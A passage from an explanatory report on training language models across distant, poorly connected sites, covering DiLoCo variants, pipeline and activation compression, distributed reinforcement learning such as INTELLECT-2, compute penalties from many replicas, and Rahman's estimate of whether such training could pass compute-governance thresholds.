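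The real experiments used only about a thousand chips, and the team chose the failure rate and cluster sizes arbitrarily. A simulator generated a timeline of failures, which the team replayed during real training runs, shrinking the batch whenever a simulated chip failed. The goodput figures are therefore modelled, while the quality results come from models the team trained. A 5-billion-parameter model with eight learners, trained under the failures expected with 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 69.7% for elastic training under the same conditions.

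*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, compares the new method's 88% goodput with 27% for conventional training, but the 27% is for training that isn't elastic. Elastic training reaches 58%.

A haven would gain less from this than a giant developer, since it would probably have far fewer chips and so fewer failures. It would gain more from the ability of a whole site to drop out without stopping the run. When the site returns, it copies the current weights and optimiser state from a healthy learner while the others continue training.

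A haven might also have to combine whatever chips it can get. The team tested mixing chips by training a 2-billion-parameter model with four learners on one type of Google chip and four on another. The slowest learner was 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added a further 10% variation in speed.

| Synchroniser's rule | Goodput | Text benchmarks | Image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
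| Wait for one, no grace window | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| Wait for one, with grace window | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

Without the grace window, the synchroniser usually combined the work of only one learner at a time, and quality fell sharply. With it, the mixed cluster lost no time and did about as well as one that waited for every learner. But these speed differences were small, so the result doesn't show that a cluster would work as well if some learners were several times slower than others.

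Extra chips can also join partway through. In one experiment, the team started with four learners and raised the number to 16 for part of the run, keeping the total amount of computing fixed. Decoupled DiLoCo took 62% of the usual time, compared with 80% for ordinary data parallelism. When the number of learners only doubled, Decoupled DiLoCo took 75% of the usual time, while ordinary data parallelism saved no time because moving the model to the new machines took as long as the extra learners saved.

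### Models too large for one node

Decoupled DiLoCo still needs a full replica of the model at every node. At ten bytes per parameter, a replica of DeepSeek-V3 takes 6.7 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 70 chips with 96 gigabytes each. A government data centre has enough memory for this, but a volunteer with one or two graphics cards has far too little. Most research on splitting a model between distant nodes therefore targets volunteers or people renting cheap, scattered machines.

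Inside a data centre, developers often split every layer across many chips, which gather the pieces when they need them. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) identifies the traffic from this method as the main reason that standard large-scale training needs links approaching a terabyte a second. Pluralis, a company that develops decentralised training, argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* for using pipelines instead, because a pipeline stage sends data only to its neighbours, whereas splitting the layers requires every node to exchange data with every other.

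An ordinary pipeline works poorly on unreliable machines because it runs at the speed of its slowest stage and stops if any machine fails. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems by assigning several machines to each stage. The software sends each small piece of the batch to a machine at the next stage, giving faster machines more work. If a machine drops out, the others at its stage take over. Every five minutes, machines can move from the least busy stage to the busiest and download the weights they need there. Machines at the same stage average their gradients, but only for their own part of the model.

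Ryabinin and colleagues also noticed that larger models suffer less from slow links. If a stage multiplies an *n* × *n* matrix of data by an *n* × *n* matrix of weights, the multiplication takes about *n*³ operations, but the result it passes on contains only *n*² numbers. Doubling *n* means eight times as much arithmetic and four times as much data to send, so the link has twice as long to carry each number. They call this the square-cube law. In a transformer with a fixed batch, doubling the width of the layers roughly quadruples the arithmetic and doubles the traffic, so the ratio of arithmetic to traffic again doubles. Adding layers of the same width doesn't help in this way, because each boundary between stages still carries as much data as before.

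They measured how busy the chips stayed over a 500-megabit-per-second link, with and without a 100-millisecond round-trip delay, which is roughly the delay between continents.

| Model | No added delay | 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Small (BERT-base) | 18% | 3% |
| Layers 4,096 wide | 32% | 15% |
| Layers 12,288 wide, as in GPT-3 | 82% | 60% |
| Layers 4,096 wide, three per node, 8-bit activations | 90% | 72% |

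Each node had a single V100, an NVIDIA chip from 2017. Newer chips finish a layer much sooner, so they would need a faster link to stay as busy.

Ryabinin and colleagues trained a language model for about four weeks on 400 cheap cloud machines with one low-power chip each. It learned at much the same rate per step as with ordinary data parallelism on 128 more powerful chips, and the machines reached 92% of the throughput they would have had with a perfect network. But the model had an unusual design in which 16 layers in a row used the same weights, so it needed as much computing as a 13-billion-parameter model despite having only 1 billion parameters. With ordinary layers, throughput fell to 46% of the ideal on the same machines and 32% on more powerful chips. The square-cube law helps, but at this size it wasn't enough to make slow links efficient for a standard model.

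A pipeline also can't skip exchanges as DiLoCo does, because a stage has nothing to work on until activations arrive. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and its largest training batches contained 3.2 million tokens. At 16 bits per number, each boundary in a pipeline would carry

3.2 million tokens × 12,288 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 79 gigabytes

in each direction for every update. A full DiLoCo message for the same model is larger, at 350 gigabytes, but if a replica sends it every 30 steps, the average is only 12 gigabytes per step.

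Compressing activations could close this gap, but it is riskier than compressing weight updates. Error feedback can later restore what compression drops from a weight update, but an error in an activation immediately affects every later layer, and each boundary adds another error. Gradients accumulate errors in the same way during the backward pass. Ryabinin and colleagues found that 8-bit activations did little harm, but that only halves the traffic compared with 16 bits.

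Pluralis went much further with a method it calls Protocol Models, which restricts the activations to a small subspace. If a list of 4,096 numbers always lies in a 41-dimensional subspace, the sender can transmit 41 coordinates and the receiver can rebuild the whole list. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) reports compression of up to 99% in both directions with no loss of quality. It also reports that models with billions of parameters trained as well over 80-megabit connections as in a data centre with 100-gigabit links. Compression on this scale would reduce the 79 gigabytes in the GPT-3 example to less than one. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis has used the method to train an 8-billion-parameter model and, with volunteers, a 7.5-billion-parameter one.

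In return, the developer gives up some freedom in designing the model. The restriction must apply during training, and it is unclear whether a model a hundred times larger would learn equally well under it. *ResBM* (2026) describes another design for pipelines over slow links and mentions plans to use it in a production system called IOTA.

A government could avoid much of this difficulty by building better links. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a pipeline across three data centres with 64 of Huawei's Ascend chips, connected by a dedicated optical network. The reasons for the project included strain on the power supply of single data centres and available chips often being scattered between regions. A haven would face both problems. If each site can hold a replica of the model, though, DiLoCo is simpler and needs less traffic.

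### Why reinforcement learning suits slow links

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. This works especially well for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. A common method, GRPO, compares each attempt with others at the same problem:

advantage = score − average score of the group

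If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and a correct answer scores 1, each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. The usual version also divides by the spread of the scores. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and that problem contributes nothing to training.

Most of the chips' time goes into generating the attempts, even though learning from an attempt takes more arithmetic than writing it, since the backward pass needs about twice as much as the forward pass. Generation is slow because it is limited by memory speed, according to Epoch AI. The model writes one token at a time, and the chips must read the model's weights from memory again for each one, so they spend much of their time waiting. Developers also discard groups of attempts with equal scores and generate more to replace them.

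Nodes that generate attempts don't need to communicate with each other. Each receives a list of problems and a copy of the model, and sends back text. If a training round uses 4,096 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, at 4 bytes per token, the text comes to 164 megabytes, while the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up more than 60 gigabytes. These nodes also need less memory than nodes that train. At 16 bits per weight, they need 2 bytes per parameter instead of 10, plus some working space.

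Most of the network traffic comes from sending out new weights after each update. If the nodes generating attempts waited for these weights, they would sit idle during every transfer. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they keep using the old weights until the new ones arrive. Training can tolerate this because software can still score attempts from a slightly outdated model, and the model can still learn from the successful ones. DiLoCo tolerates delay less well because a late outer gradient changes the weights directly.

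### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect, a company that organises decentralised training, tried this with contributors around the world. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) first tested how much delay the method could tolerate. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on attempts generated with weights up to four steps old, and its rewards rose just as they did without delay.

The main run started with QwQ-32B, a published reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. A trusted central cluster did the training, while contributors generated the attempts on their own machines. Epoch AI puts the number of contributing nodes at more than 800. Relay servers sent the new weights to the contributors, and other trusted machines checked that the contributors had used the right model.

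Each round used 16 attempts at each of 256 problems. Sending out the 62 gigabytes of weights took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits a second. In the run with the longest attempts, collecting enough checked attempts for a batch took another 29 minutes. The total of 43 minutes is about two of the cluster's 21-minute training rounds, which is consistent with the team's decision to train on attempts generated with weights two steps old. The central cluster was rarely idle, and generation used around 4 to 4.5 times as much computing as training.

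The model improved only slightly. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, and its score on a programming benchmark rose from 66.1% to 67.8%. Its score for following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to QwQ-32B's extensive earlier reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that scattered machines can do most of the computation without slowing down the central cluster, but weaker evidence that such training produces large gains in ability.

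The team also had trouble keeping training stable, though it didn't attribute this to the distance between machines. GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by a ratio, the token's current probability divided by its probability at the start of the round. For unsuccessful attempts, the standard formula puts no upper limit on this ratio, so a few tokens could cause enormous updates. Capping the ratio at 4 helped considerably. The larger models still became less stable as training went on, which the team could delay but not prevent.

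### How small the weight updates are

Sending all 62 gigabytes to every node after each round is mostly unnecessary. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the weights a node uses don't change from one step to the next. The five models it tested came from three families and had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters.

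Rounding explains why so few weights change at each step, even though nearly all of them have a gradient. The trainer stores weights at 32 bits, but the model runs on 16-bit copies in a format called BF16. A change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight usually disappears when the trainer rounds the weight to BF16. For a weight of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.00004. Reinforcement learning uses very small steps, typically around 0.000003, so it would take about 13 steps in the same direction to change the 16-bit copy. The trainer's 32-bit weights accumulate these small changes until they are large enough to survive rounding.

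The trainer can therefore send only the 16-bit weights that have changed, along with their positions. Each node inserts them into its old copy, which gives exactly the same weights as downloading the whole model. In a live test over the public internet with 7-billion-parameter models, this reduced the average transfer from 14 gigabytes to 108 megabytes, about 130 times less. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also found that more than 99% of weights often stay the same, and reports a similar hundredfold saving. If a hundredfold saving held for INTELLECT-2, its 14-minute transfers would take less than 10 seconds at the same speed.

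This trick depends on the small steps of reinforcement learning, so it won't work nearly as well for pre-training, where the steps are much larger. Miahi and Belilovsky found that reinforcement learning became unstable when the step size exceeded about 0.000005.

They also tried splitting the training itself between four nodes, using DiLoCo. Each node sent only the parts of its update large enough to change a 16-bit weight, and saved the rest for later. On mathematics problems, the models did as well as with normal DiLoCo, and for the 7-billion-parameter model each message shrank from 30.5 to 1.77 gigabytes. But the nodes had to synchronise every 4 to 8 steps, much more often than in pre-training. The machines generating attempts received new weights only when the trainers synchronised, so with longer gaps they used more outdated weights.

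As a result, the trainers needed much faster links than the machines generating attempts. For the 7-billion-parameter model, with 50 seconds of computing between exchanges, Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that keeping chips busy 90% of the time takes 0.2 gigabits a second for sending out weights and 2.6 for synchronising trainers. A haven would probably do better to keep the trainers at one site and spread out only the generation. *ECHO-2* (2026) does this, training on a small group of data-centre chips and generating attempts on a mixed pool of machines elsewhere. It reports the same quality as centralised training for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, at a substantially lower cost. *AuroraRL* (2026) also claims to train over widely separated chips without losing accuracy.

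### If reinforcement learning takes a larger share

As reinforcement learning takes up more of the computing used to train a model, a smaller share of that computing needs fast links. If generation takes four fifths of the computing in this stage, as in INTELLECT-2, and reinforcement learning makes up half of all training computing, 40% of the total can run on scattered machines that hardly communicate. If reinforcement learning makes up 90%, the figure is 72%. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share to keep growing as models reason for longer. Prime Intellect has a commercial interest in that prediction, but it is plausible, since longer attempts mean more computing for each copy of the weights a node downloads.

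A haven could reduce its need for fast links even more by skipping pre-training and starting from a model that somebody else has published, as Prime Intellect did. The final model's capability would depend on how good the published model is and how much reinforcement learning can improve it. INTELLECT-2's small gains don't establish how large that improvement can be.

According to *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), it is also difficult to join chips that belong to different institutions, because each has its own firewalls and incompatible software. A government running its own sites would largely avoid this problem.

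The published tests are still modest, however, and mostly involve mathematics and programming problems that software can score quickly. Miahi and Belilovsky leave longer tasks, in which a model takes many actions before it gets a score, for future work. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a later and larger project, at a central site. That may be easier for a company that can rent a well-connected cluster, but a haven might not be able to rent one.

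## What distribution costs in compute

A distributed run can need more compute than a single-site run even if its chips never wait for the network. Replicas that train separately usually produce a slightly worse model, so the developer has to use more chips or train for longer to make up the difference. The extra compute is small for a large model trained with a handful of replicas, but it could be very large with thousands of replicas, and nobody has measured it at that scale.

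### How the penalty changes with model size

The most careful measurements come from Charles and colleagues, who trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They trained each size in the ordinary way and with DiLoCo, using one, two, four or eight replicas and *H* = 30. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each case, so neither method had to use settings chosen for the other. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter. This is the Chinchilla ratio, which is roughly the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text.

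The team then trained two larger models, with 4 and 10 billion parameters, using settings predicted from the smaller ones. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's final loss was than that of ordinary training.

| Parameters | Loss, ordinary training | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
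| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Larger models clearly suffer less. With two replicas, DiLoCo even does slightly better than ordinary training from 2.4 billion parameters upwards.

It is less clear that the penalty keeps shrinking. With four replicas it fell steadily up to 2.4 billion parameters and then stayed at about 0.3%. The curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to the smaller models, where *N* is the number of parameters, had suggested something better:

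ordinary training: loss = 18.129 × *N*^(−0.0953)

four replicas: loss = 19.762 × *N*^(−0.0992)

The second curve starts higher but falls faster, and the two cross at around 4 billion parameters. At 10 billion, DiLoCo with four replicas was predicted to be about 0.3% ahead, but it was 0.3% behind. The team didn't tune the settings for the 10-billion-parameter runs, which may explain the difference. The curve for eight replicas catches up with ordinary training at around 10 billion parameters, but the team didn't train anything larger than 2.4 billion with eight.

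*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports results for eight replicas with larger models, of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. These scored as well on benchmarks as models trained in the ordinary way. This is encouraging, but benchmark scores are noisier than the loss, so a 1% higher loss might not show up in them.

### Longer gaps between exchanges

Charles and colleagues also varied *H* from 1 to 300. Synchronising at every step (*H* = 1) gave the worst results. Above that, the loss rose with *H*, but more slowly for larger models, so they concluded that large models can be synchronised quite rarely.

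*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports the opposite trend at *H* = 1,000. Waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges did little harm to a model of 160 million parameters, but noticeably more to models of 600 million and 1.5 billion. The smallest model was trained on a different dataset, so size may not be the only reason. The interval is also well outside the range that Charles and colleagues tried. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a very large model can train for thousands of steps between exchanges.

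At moderate values, *H* matters less than the number of replicas. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a 178-million-parameter model with eight replicas. Raising *H* from 30 to 240, so that the replicas communicated an eighth as often, increased the loss by 2.0%. Doubling the replicas to 16 with *H* still at 30 increased it by nearly as much, 1.9%.

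### From loss to compute

A 1% difference in loss sounds trivial, but loss falls so slowly as compute grows that closing the gap can be expensive. Researchers count compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, and estimate the total for a training run as

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

With 20 tokens per parameter, this comes to 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*². Compute therefore grows with the square of the model's size. Since the loss in ordinary training falls in proportion to *N*^(−0.0953), it falls in proportion to compute^(−0.0477). Turning this round gives the extra compute needed to cancel a rise in loss:

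extra compute = (loss with DiLoCo / loss with ordinary training)^21

Making up for a loss that is 1% too high therefore takes about 23% more compute. For eight replicas, the formula gives a compute multiplier of 2.2 at 35 million parameters and 1.25 at 2.4 billion.

Epoch AI used the same experiments to estimate that going from one node to eight is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in compute. This is a little higher than 1.25, partly because the starting point is DiLoCo with one replica, which does slightly better than ordinary training. Epoch AI then extrapolates "naively" to 10,000 nodes and gets a factor of 6. It doesn't spell out the calculation, but the figure matches the assumption that every eightfold increase in nodes costs another factor of 1.5. Getting from 1 to 10,000 takes log₈ 10,000, or about 4.43, eightfold increases, and

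1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

The weak point in the estimate is the assumption that each eightfold increase in replicas carries the same compute penalty. The data include only one such increase, from one replica to eight, so they can't show whether the next would carry a larger penalty. Charles and colleagues had some evidence that it would. When they tested several formulas on held-out results, the one that implies a constant penalty per doubling made the largest errors. The most accurate formula put the number of replicas in an exponent, which makes the penalty grow with each doubling.

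### Measurements with up to 128 replicas

Horoi and colleagues have since tested DiLoCo with many more than eight replicas, and each doubling raised the loss by more than the last. For a model with 178 million parameters, going from one replica to two raised the loss by 0.5%, while going from 64 to 128 raised it by 5.0%. With 128 replicas, the loss was 16.5% higher than with ordinary training.

However, the penalty depends heavily on the optimiser. Horoi and colleagues changed the outer step in their method, IsoLoCo, which averages the replicas' updates and then evens out the strength of the different directions in each weight matrix so that a few don't dominate. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) kept the outer step unchanged and replaced AdamW inside each replica. One replacement, SPlus, did especially well with many replicas. The table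 shows the rise in loss at *H* = 30.

| Replicas | DiLoCo, 178 million parameters | DiLoCo, 512 million | IsoLoCo, 512 million | SPlus, 512 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.4% | +1.6% | −0.9% | 0.0% |
| 16 | +4.3% | +2.8% | −0.2% | +0.3% |
| 32 | +6.8% | +5.1% | +1.6% | +0.6% |
| 64 | +10.9% | +8.7% | +3.2% | +1.4% |

By the formula above, the 8.7% for DiLoCo with 64 replicas is equivalent to a nearly sixfold loss of compute. This conversion is rough, because the formula comes from models trained on different text. Epoch AI's method would predict a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. So for small models trained with standard DiLoCo, the naive extrapolation is already far too low at 64 replicas, let alone 10,000.

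The last column makes distributed training look slightly better than it should because it compares SPlus with ordinary training that also uses SPlus. A developer with a single large site would choose the optimiser that works best there, which in these tests was SOAP. Compared with ordinary training using SOAP, SPlus with 96 replicas had a 3.9% higher loss, equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 2.2. For standard DiLoCo with 96 replicas, the equivalent factor was about 10, even compared with ordinary training using AdamW.

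Belilovsky and colleagues also have a good explanation for the penalty. In ordinary training, AdamW sets the size of each weight's step from the averaged gradient, but in DiLoCo each replica does this separately and the averaging comes afterwards. The results differ, just as the average of two square roots differs from the square root of the average. Adding replicas makes this worse because each one gets a smaller share of the batch, so its gradients are noisier.

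They tested this by having 64 replicas average their weights after every step, which left no time for them to drift apart. The loss was still 9.6% above that of ordinary training, compared with 11.4% for DiLoCo at *H* = 30. The two runs combined the replicas differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but most of the extra loss evidently didn't come from the long gaps between synchronisations. Synchronising more often would recover little of it, unless the developer returned to averaging gradients before the optimiser uses them, as ordinary training does.

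With AdamW, the noise also tends to be largest in directions where the loss curves sharply, which is where it does most harm. Belilovsky and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss in the direction where the replicas' updates were noisiest. With AdamW and 64 replicas, it was 460 to 730 times the curvature in a random direction. With SPlus, which spreads the noise much more evenly, it was 1.5 times.

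These results are promising for training with many replicas, but the models are small. Horoi and colleagues' largest model had 1 billion parameters, and they trained it with only eight replicas. They haven't combined IsoLoCo with heavy compression, and SPlus needs more memory than AdamW. Larger models may also help less when there are many replicas. Going from 178 to 512 million parameters cut DiLoCo's penalty by a third with eight replicas, but by only a fifth with 64.

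Some methods that keep replicas training while they wait for the network add a further penalty. In Eager DiLoCo, for example, each replica uses its own outer gradient as a stand-in until the average arrives. *LACCO* (2026) reports that this made almost no difference with two replicas of a 134-million-parameter model. With 16 replicas, the loss was 3.445, compared with 3.143 for standard DiLoCo, because a single replica's update is a worse estimate of the average when there are more replicas. LACCO's own method of overlapping communication with training reached 3.154, so a developer can avoid most of this penalty.

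### Rahman's efficiency model

Rahman (2026), of MIRI, estimates the combined effect of these factors in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* The paper examines whether a developer could train very large models on many small nodes connected by ordinary internet lines, with each node too small to fall under proposed reporting rules. This would be harder than training openly at a few large sites, as a haven might.

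The model starts with nominal compute, the number of operations that the chips carry out for training. It converts this into local-equivalent compute, the amount that a single well-connected site would need for the same result:

local-equivalent compute = nominal compute × *η*

*η* = *η*_H × *η*_comp × *η*_rep × *η*_act

Each factor is the share of compute that remains after one kind of loss.

| Factor | Source of the loss | Rahman's values |
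|---|---|---|
| *η*_H | Long gaps between exchanges | about 0.90 to 0.98 |
| *η*_comp | Compressing weight updates | 0.99 at 150-fold compression |
| *η*_rep | Averaging many different replicas | 0.15 to 0.90 |
| *η*_act | Compressing activations when a model is split between nodes | 1 if the model isn't split; 0.56 for eight stages on conservative assumptions |

The first factor falls with the logarithm of *H*:

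*η*_H = 1 − *α* log₁₀ *H*

For a model of 250 billion parameters, Rahman sets *α* at about 0.05. With *H* = 50, the run keeps 1 − 0.05 × 1.7, or about 91%, of its compute. Rahman follows Charles and colleagues in making *α* smaller for larger models. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* casts some doubt on that for very long gaps, but Rahman's main results use values of *H* below 20, where any error would be small.

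The compression factor looks optimistic. When Sarfi and colleagues increased compression from 60-fold to 188-fold in their 512-million-parameter model, the harm was equivalent, by the formula above, to losing half the compute, not 1%. Rahman relies instead on Covenant-72B, a much larger model whose developers compressed their updates 146-fold and reported negligible harm. Larger models may well tolerate compression better, but nobody trained Covenant-72B without compression for comparison.

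The number of replicas matters most in nearly all of Rahman's runs. At the bottom of the range, only 15% of the compute is effective, close to the figure of about 17% implied by Horoi and colleagues' results for standard DiLoCo with 64 replicas and 512 million parameters. Rahman's models are hundreds of times larger, and the runs with the worst penalties have many more replicas. The estimate therefore depends on the benefit of larger models roughly cancelling the harm from extra replicas.

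A second adjustment deals with models that are the wrong size. Small nodes don't have enough memory for a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. This is called overtraining. Extra text helps less and less as a model runs out of capacity to learn from it, and a larger model would have made better use of the same compute. Rahman therefore multiplies by another factor, *χ*:

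quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × *χ*

This is the compute a single site would need to produce an equally good model of the best size. Some overtraining is deliberate, because a smaller model takes less compute to run, and Rahman acknowledges that *χ* penalizes modest overtraining too heavily. Overtraining doesn't seem to make DiLoCo work less well. Charles and colleagues trained models with up to four replicas on 16 times the recommended amount of text, and the pattern of results hardly changed.

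### Two runs worked through

Rahman's simulator searches for the cheapest way to reach a given amount of local-equivalent compute. The table shows two of its results from start to finish.

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Nominal compute | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| *η* | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Local-equivalent compute | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| *χ* | 0.98 | 0.21 |
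| Quality-adjusted compute | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Share of nominal compute kept | 78% | 8% |

The smaller run wastes little compute because it needs few replicas and its model is close to the recommended size. In the larger run, only about one in twelve operations contributes to the model's quality, and overtraining wastes more compute than distribution does. Its model has 180 billion parameters and trains on 51 times the recommended amount of text per parameter. With the same compute, a developer with enough memory would train a model about seven times as large on a seventh of the text.

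It is also doubtful that so much text exists. Dividing 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 6 × 180 billion parameters gives about 235 trillion tokens, roughly 16 times what DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. Rahman assumes that the developer has enough good text to avoid repeating any, and describes the requirement as tens of trillions of tokens, which is already more than developers have collected from the open web. The figures in the table imply several times that. Repeating text would further reduce the model's quality, and the simulator doesn't account for this.

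Rahman puts the up-front hardware cost at $1.6 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ (the threshold in the EU AI Act) and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶ (the threshold in California's SB 53). Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ multiplies the cost by more than 120, but quality-adjusted compute by only a little over 3. Returns are even worse near the top of this range, where the 10²⁶ run needs about 60% more hardware spending than a run with the local-equivalent compute of GPT-5 and provides only about 10% more quality-adjusted compute.

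These runs can take up to two years. Rahman derives this limit from the idea that a very long run is pointless if a shorter one, started later with better chips and methods, would overtake it. The longest sensible run is

*T* = 1 / (*g*_H + *g*_S + *g*_I)

where the three terms are the growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. At today's rates, *T* is about four and a half months. For a world that tightly restricts AI development, Rahman assumes growth of 6%, 50% and 3% a year. As continuous rates these add up to 0.49, and *T* is about 740 days. A haven could therefore pay for some of its inefficiency with time if the rest of the world had slowed down. It would have much less time to spare in a race with developers elsewhere.

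Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo works best with larger batches than ordinary training. Their fitted formula implies that the best batch for eight replicas is about twice as large as for one, so a developer with enough chips can save time by training in fewer steps.

### Would the result match frontier models?

Rahman concludes that distributed training can pass every existing or proposed compute threshold and produce models "as capable as current frontier models". The results support the first claim better than the second. Legal thresholds count the operations used in training, however inefficiently the developer uses them, so a run of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would certainly cross California's. But capability depends on quality-adjusted compute, which reaches only 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the largest run.

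That is the amount Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about a third of its estimate for GPT-5. In December 2025, Epoch AI wrote that the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used about 1,000 times as much compute as the biggest pre-training runs over the internet. It put those runs at up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies up to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest models, nearly 30 times the quality-adjusted compute of Rahman's largest run.

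A model trained this way in 2026 would probably be much better than GPT-4, because training methods have improved. Rahman cites an estimate that pre-training algorithms become three times as efficient every year. But developers with large sites benefit from better algorithms too, so this doesn't close the gap. By Rahman's figures, a developer using distributed training would be well behind the frontier, but its model would still be trained with far more compute than the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the strictest proposal the paper considers.

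### How far the estimates can be trusted

Rahman fitted the main penalties to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, then extrapolated them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many replicas. Rahman considers the general finding about crossing thresholds robust but says the precise figures become very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. The penalty for splitting a model between nodes is particularly sensitive to assumptions. For a run with 2,000 nodes and eight pipeline stages, conservative assumptions lower the estimate of quality-adjusted compute by 49% compared with Rahman's best guess.

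The conversion from loss to compute is also uncertain. The Chinchilla formula behind *χ* is based on models with up to 280 billion parameters and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the largest run uses hundreds of times more compute than any model in the data. Rahman notes that the error could be in either direction.

Newer results for standard DiLoCo with 64 to 128 replicas suggest that the compute penalty grows faster than a simple extrapolation from small numbers of replicas would predict. But results for SPlus and IsoLoCo, both published after Rahman's paper, suggest that a better optimiser could remove much of the penalty.

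A haven with a few large sites could avoid most of this uncertainty. With one replica per site, it could stay within the two to eight replicas that Charles and colleagues tested, and each site could have enough memory for a model of a sensible size. It would still depend on the penalty staying small as models grow. The 10-billion-parameter runs in that study used about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP each, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be more than 8,000 times larger.

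## What has been trained this way so far

Several groups have trained language models over slow links between distant sites. The largest finished run appears to be Covenant-72B, from March 2026. It used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier run that has a public estimate, mostly due to its smaller number of chips. This matters for a haven because a government might own far more chips than any volunteer network has gathered.

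The table covers the main runs in which data crossed long distances. For Covenant-72B, the FLOP figure is 6 × parameters × tokens.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B | Google DeepMind's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion | 12 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion | not stated |
| FLOP | 6 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²² | not stated |
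| Nodes at one time | up to 14, with 8 H100s each | up to 20, with at least 8 B200s each | about 60 from volunteers, 44 from Pluralis | four US regions |
| Link | public internet | public internet | public internet, at least 200 megabits a second | 2 to 5 gigabits a second |
| Efficiency | chips computing 82–84% of the time | chips computing 94.5% of the time | 63% of a data centre's tokens per unit of computing power | not stated |

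### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience

Prime Intellect began in 2024 with OpenDiLoCo, an open-source version of DiLoCo, which it used to train a model of about 1 billion parameters on machines in three countries. INTELLECT-1, a model ten times as large, followed later that year. Only approved participants could join, and they synchronised every 100 steps, sending their updates as 8-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI, the nodes trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then synchronised for 7 minutes, so they computed 84% of the time. *Covenant-72B*, the paper on a later model of that name, reports an average synchronisation time of 8.3 minutes for INTELLECT-1, which lowers the share to 82%.

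INTELLECT-1 was weak, but so were most models trained with that little compute. Epoch AI estimates that it would score about 98 on its index of general capability, similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model from around the same time trained with similar compute. The Covenant-72B team tested several models in the same way on seven benchmarks, three of which are in the table. K2 comes from the LLM360 project and the Llama 2 models from Meta. The FLOP figures are again calculated from parameter and token counts.

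| Model | Trained | FLOP | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | over the internet | 6.0 × 10²² | 44.8% | 70.3% | 32.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | in a data centre | 8.4 × 10²² | 45.1% | 76.2% | 41.7% |
| Consilience 40B | over the internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 31.1% | 63.7% | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 56.8% | 80.6% | 67.1% |
| K2 (65B) | in a data centre | 5.5 × 10²³ | 53.8% | 82.9% | 65.5% |
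| Llama 2 70B | in a data centre | 8.4 × 10²³ | 57.4% | 84.3% | 65.6% |

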